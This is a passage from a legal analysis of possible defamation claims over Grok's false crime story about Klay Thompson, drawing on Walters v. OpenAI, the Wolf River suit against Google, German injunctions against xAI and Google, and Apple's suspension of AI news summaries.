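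Thompson's lawyers would also have had to choose a defendant. In April 2024 X, which published the story, and xAI, which made Grok, were still separate companies. X would have been the more obvious target, although the AI Incident Database lists only xAI as the presumed developer and deployer. Suing both would have been safest. If Thompson had sued only X, X could have argued that xAI was another "information content provider" and that Section 230 therefore protected X even if Grok had written every word. That defense would have been weaker if X had helped write Grok's instructions. The two companies merged in March 2025, and according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), Musk's SpaceX now owns both.

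### What harm could he have shown?

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the kind of evidence that Thompson lacked. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI summaries falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. According to the complaint, one customer asked about the lawsuit and canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive said there was no such lawsuit. Wolf River claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

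The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls this case considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts. That decision did not address whether Google had defamed anyone, and searches found no later ruling.

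Nobody is known to have canceled anything because of the Thompson story, and the fans whose replies reporters quoted were joking about it. That might not have defeated his claim, because Adams held that Delaware requires proof only that a reader would understand a false statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it. Starbuck could also rely on emotional distress, because he had received death threats and described fearing an attack on his family, but there is no evidence that Grok's story upset Thompson.

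Thompson might not have needed to prove a financial loss. Many states presume some damage when a publisher falsely accuses a person of a crime, and the Supreme Court allows this if the plaintiff proves actual malice. A jury would still have had to decide how much to award, and X's lawyers could have pointed out that the Dallas Mavericks signed him less than three months after the false report.

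## Does the warning that Grok can make mistakes protect X?

The warning would probably have helped X a little in an American court, but X could not have relied on it alone. The closest American ruling concerns a chatbot's private answer to one well-informed journalist. Two German courts have ordered AI companies to stop repeating false statements, but neither had to weigh a warning like the one under Grok's story.

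### Two sentences of small print

The disclaimer read, "Grok is an early feature and can make mistakes. Verify its outputs." According to Engadget, X put it in fine print beneath the story, so readers reached it only after a headline and five sentences in the style of a crime report. PC Gamer reported that X attached the same warning to Grok's other reports. Readers therefore could not use the warning to tell this false story from an accurate one.

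The only hint in the item itself that the story might be false was the word "bizarre", which Grok used in both the headline and the first sentence. Engadget was amused that Grok had noted how odd the story was and published it anyway. But reporters often call true stories bizarre, and the word may have attracted more readers than it made suspicious.

The warning told users to verify Grok's output, and fans mocked it by posting that the story was true. Engadget thought the warning had backfired. The jokes also suggest that it reached people who didn't need it, since anyone who joked about verifying the story had read the warning and probably knew what had happened in the game.

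Readers would have had trouble following the advice on X, because the posts below the summary were probably the same jokes that Grok had taken literally. Anyone who didn't recognize them as jokes could easily have made the same mistake.

Readers could easily find the result of the game outside X, and anyone who knew that a "brick" is a badly missed shot could then understand the jokes. It was harder to confirm that no crime had happened, because newspapers don't normally report the absence of a crime, and a reader who found no coverage that night might have assumed that reporters had not caught up yet. By the next day, several articles had explained the mistake, and a quick search would have found them. X could have helped by stating that the summary came from users' unverified posts, as its later disclaimer partly did.

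### The best case for a warning

X's best precedent would have been *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial judge decided in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs and campaigns for gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary falsely described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

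Riehl had plenty of reasons to doubt ChatGPT's accusation. The ABA Journal reported that when he first gave ChatGPT a link to the lawsuit, it responded that it could not open the link. It also warned him that it had no information about the period when the lawsuit began, according to an article from AEI, a conservative think tank. The law professor Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and sat on the foundation's board. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

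Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could have "reasonably understood" it as describing actual facts. Partly because of the warnings, Judge Tracie Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the output without trying to verify it, which helped defeat the claim.

Walters would have lost even without OpenAI's warnings. Judge Cason found no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Cason answered that such a rule would make the company liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent errors. She also classified Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice, relying on evidence from OpenAI's expert that Walters had not tried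 to rebut. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had not requested a retraction, which he needed to do to recover punitive damages.

AEI argues that the ruling encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. That is a good argument for specific warnings. When a program reports that it cannot open a document, the user learns why its summary of that document is suspect. The argument is weaker for a general warning that a company can print under everything it publishes at almost no cost. Goldman points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers were enough to defeat a claim, suing over AI errors would be pointless. He also cautions that such a weak case offers only limited lessons for others.

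### One reader or many

Thompson's situation differed from Walters's in most of the respects that mattered to Cason.

| | ChatGPT on Walters | Grok on Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the text | Riehl, in several attempts | Nobody |
| Audience | One journalist | X's paying subscribers, in unknown numbers |
| Form | A chatbot's reply | A headline and paragraph on a page of trending news |
| Warnings | General disclaimers and messages about this particular request | Two general sentences in small print |
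| What readers knew | Riehl knew the foundation and ChatGPT's habits | Basketball fans knew the joke, but other subscribers may not have |

Unlike Riehl, who kept asking after the program had responded that it could not do what he wanted, X's subscribers had only opened a page where people look for news. A 2026 article on the media law blog Inforrm argues that the real test for courts will be falsehoods that spread widely and that people rely on. It adds that Cason's view of the reasonable user may become harder to defend as people trust AI more.

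*Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, as saying that companies can't get around defamation law "just by slapping a disclaimer on". He gives the example of a speaker who announces that everything he says may be unreliable and then calls somebody a murderer. But he concedes that a disclaimer can make a statement seem less like an assertion.

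A legal rule that makes people responsible for accusations they repeat supports Thompson. The Volokh Conspiracy cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which applies this rule even to people who say they don't believe the accusation. X distanced itself less from the story, since it warned only that Grok can make mistakes.

The warning might have helped X more on the question of fault. Cason counted OpenAI's warnings to users among its efforts to deal with errors, and X could have presented its own warning the same way. Thompson's lawyers would have replied that the warning proves X knew Grok was unreliable. But such general knowledge falls short of actual malice, so Thompson would probably have lost on this point with or without the warning.

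### Grok's post about Campact

On 6 August 2025, the Grok account on X replied in German to a user with a list of organizations it called heavily dependent on state funding. It included Campact, a campaigning association, and wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. But private donations finance Campact, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025).

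Because the claim was damaging in its context, the judges required xAI to show that it was true. The company had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point, so the judges treated the claim as false. They also rejected the idea that users don't take an AI's statements as factual, because Grok described its own statements as based on facts and users would therefore give them particular weight. xAI operated the account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there.

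heise online noted that xAI could still contest the order and that the main proceedings were pending. It is unclear whether the company did so.

### Google's AI Overviews

The second ruling concerns the AI-generated summaries that Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. The summary for that search began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. The first source cited in the summary was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

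The publisher and its subsidiary emailed Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. According to the companies, a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements.

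Google had argued that sensible users would see from the links that the overview was based on other people's content, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that anyone liable for a statement is not normally released from that liability because readers could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this reasoning to people who read only the front page of a magazine, if the text there makes sense by itself. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The same is true of X's news summaries.

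The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges also worried that the publishers might otherwise have no adequate way to protect themselves, since no website had made the accusation in that form. Thompson would have had a similar problem, since he could not have sued the fans over their joke.

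However, the judges also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, whereas Grok's story included one in small print. PPC Land reported that Google had relied on a label identifying the text as AI-generated and that the court found it insufficient. The judgment itself discusses the links and users' general knowledge of AI, but not whether such a label was an adequate warning. The Hamburg decision does not mention a disclaimer. A more prominent warning might therefore still make a difference in Germany.

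Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026), and searches found no decision on the appeal. Other German courts are considering similar questions. PPC Land describes a September 2025 case brought by surgeons, in which a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview but rejected the claim because the text was not false when read in full.

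### Why the German rulings don't predict an American result

The German courts required the companies to prove the truth of claims that seriously damaged the plaintiffs' reputations. The Munich publishers lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collector, because they had to prove it false and offered no evidence. In an American case about a matter of public concern, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the statement is false. This difference would hardly have affected Thompson, who could easily have shown that Grok's story was false.

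Fault would have mattered much more in a US lawsuit by Thompson, who would have had to prove actual malice to win. LG München I stated that fault is irrelevant to this kind of injunction, so the publishers did not have to prove what anybody at Google knew or should have known. A German claim for damages, however, generally requires intent or negligence, so neither ruling establishes that xAI or Google would have to pay compensation.

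The courts also banned specific statements and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, a remedy that Thompson could hardly have obtained. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google was showing different overviews, which expressly distinguished the publisher's shop from a dubious company. The judges issued the order anyway, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the old claims again.

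American judges very rarely ban speech before a final judgment, because the First Amendment strongly disfavors such orders. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed judges to forbid someone from repeating a statement, but only after a trial found it defamatory. Thompson would have gained little from such an order, since Grok's story had disappeared long before any trial could have ended.

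Suing in Hamburg would probably not have helped Thompson either. The court there accepted the Campact case because the post was in German, was directed at German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the judges did not rely on Grok's general availability in Germany. An English-language story about an American athlete and a supposed crime in California lacks those connections to Germany.

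### Apple turned its news summaries off

Apple eventually did more than add a warning when its AI news summaries included false reports. In December 2024, the BBC complained about an iPhone notification that falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In January, another summary announced the winner of the darts world championship before the final had started.

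Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when a notification was an AI summary. On 16 January 2025, it announced that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. The change began with a test version of its next software update. Apple kept summaries for other kinds of apps, so it did not have to give up the whole feature to stop the false headlines.

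This response was slow, coming more than a month after the BBC's complaint. Apple also faced pressure that X did not face over Thompson. Apple's errors appeared under the names of news organizations, which had reputations to protect and could complain publicly. Grok's story carried no newspaper's name, Thompson is not known to have complained, and X kept its feature running.

Apple brought the news summaries back later in 2025 with its own warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning. But it put the warning on the screen where users choose whether to turn the summaries on, so they could read it before seeing any AI-written headlines.
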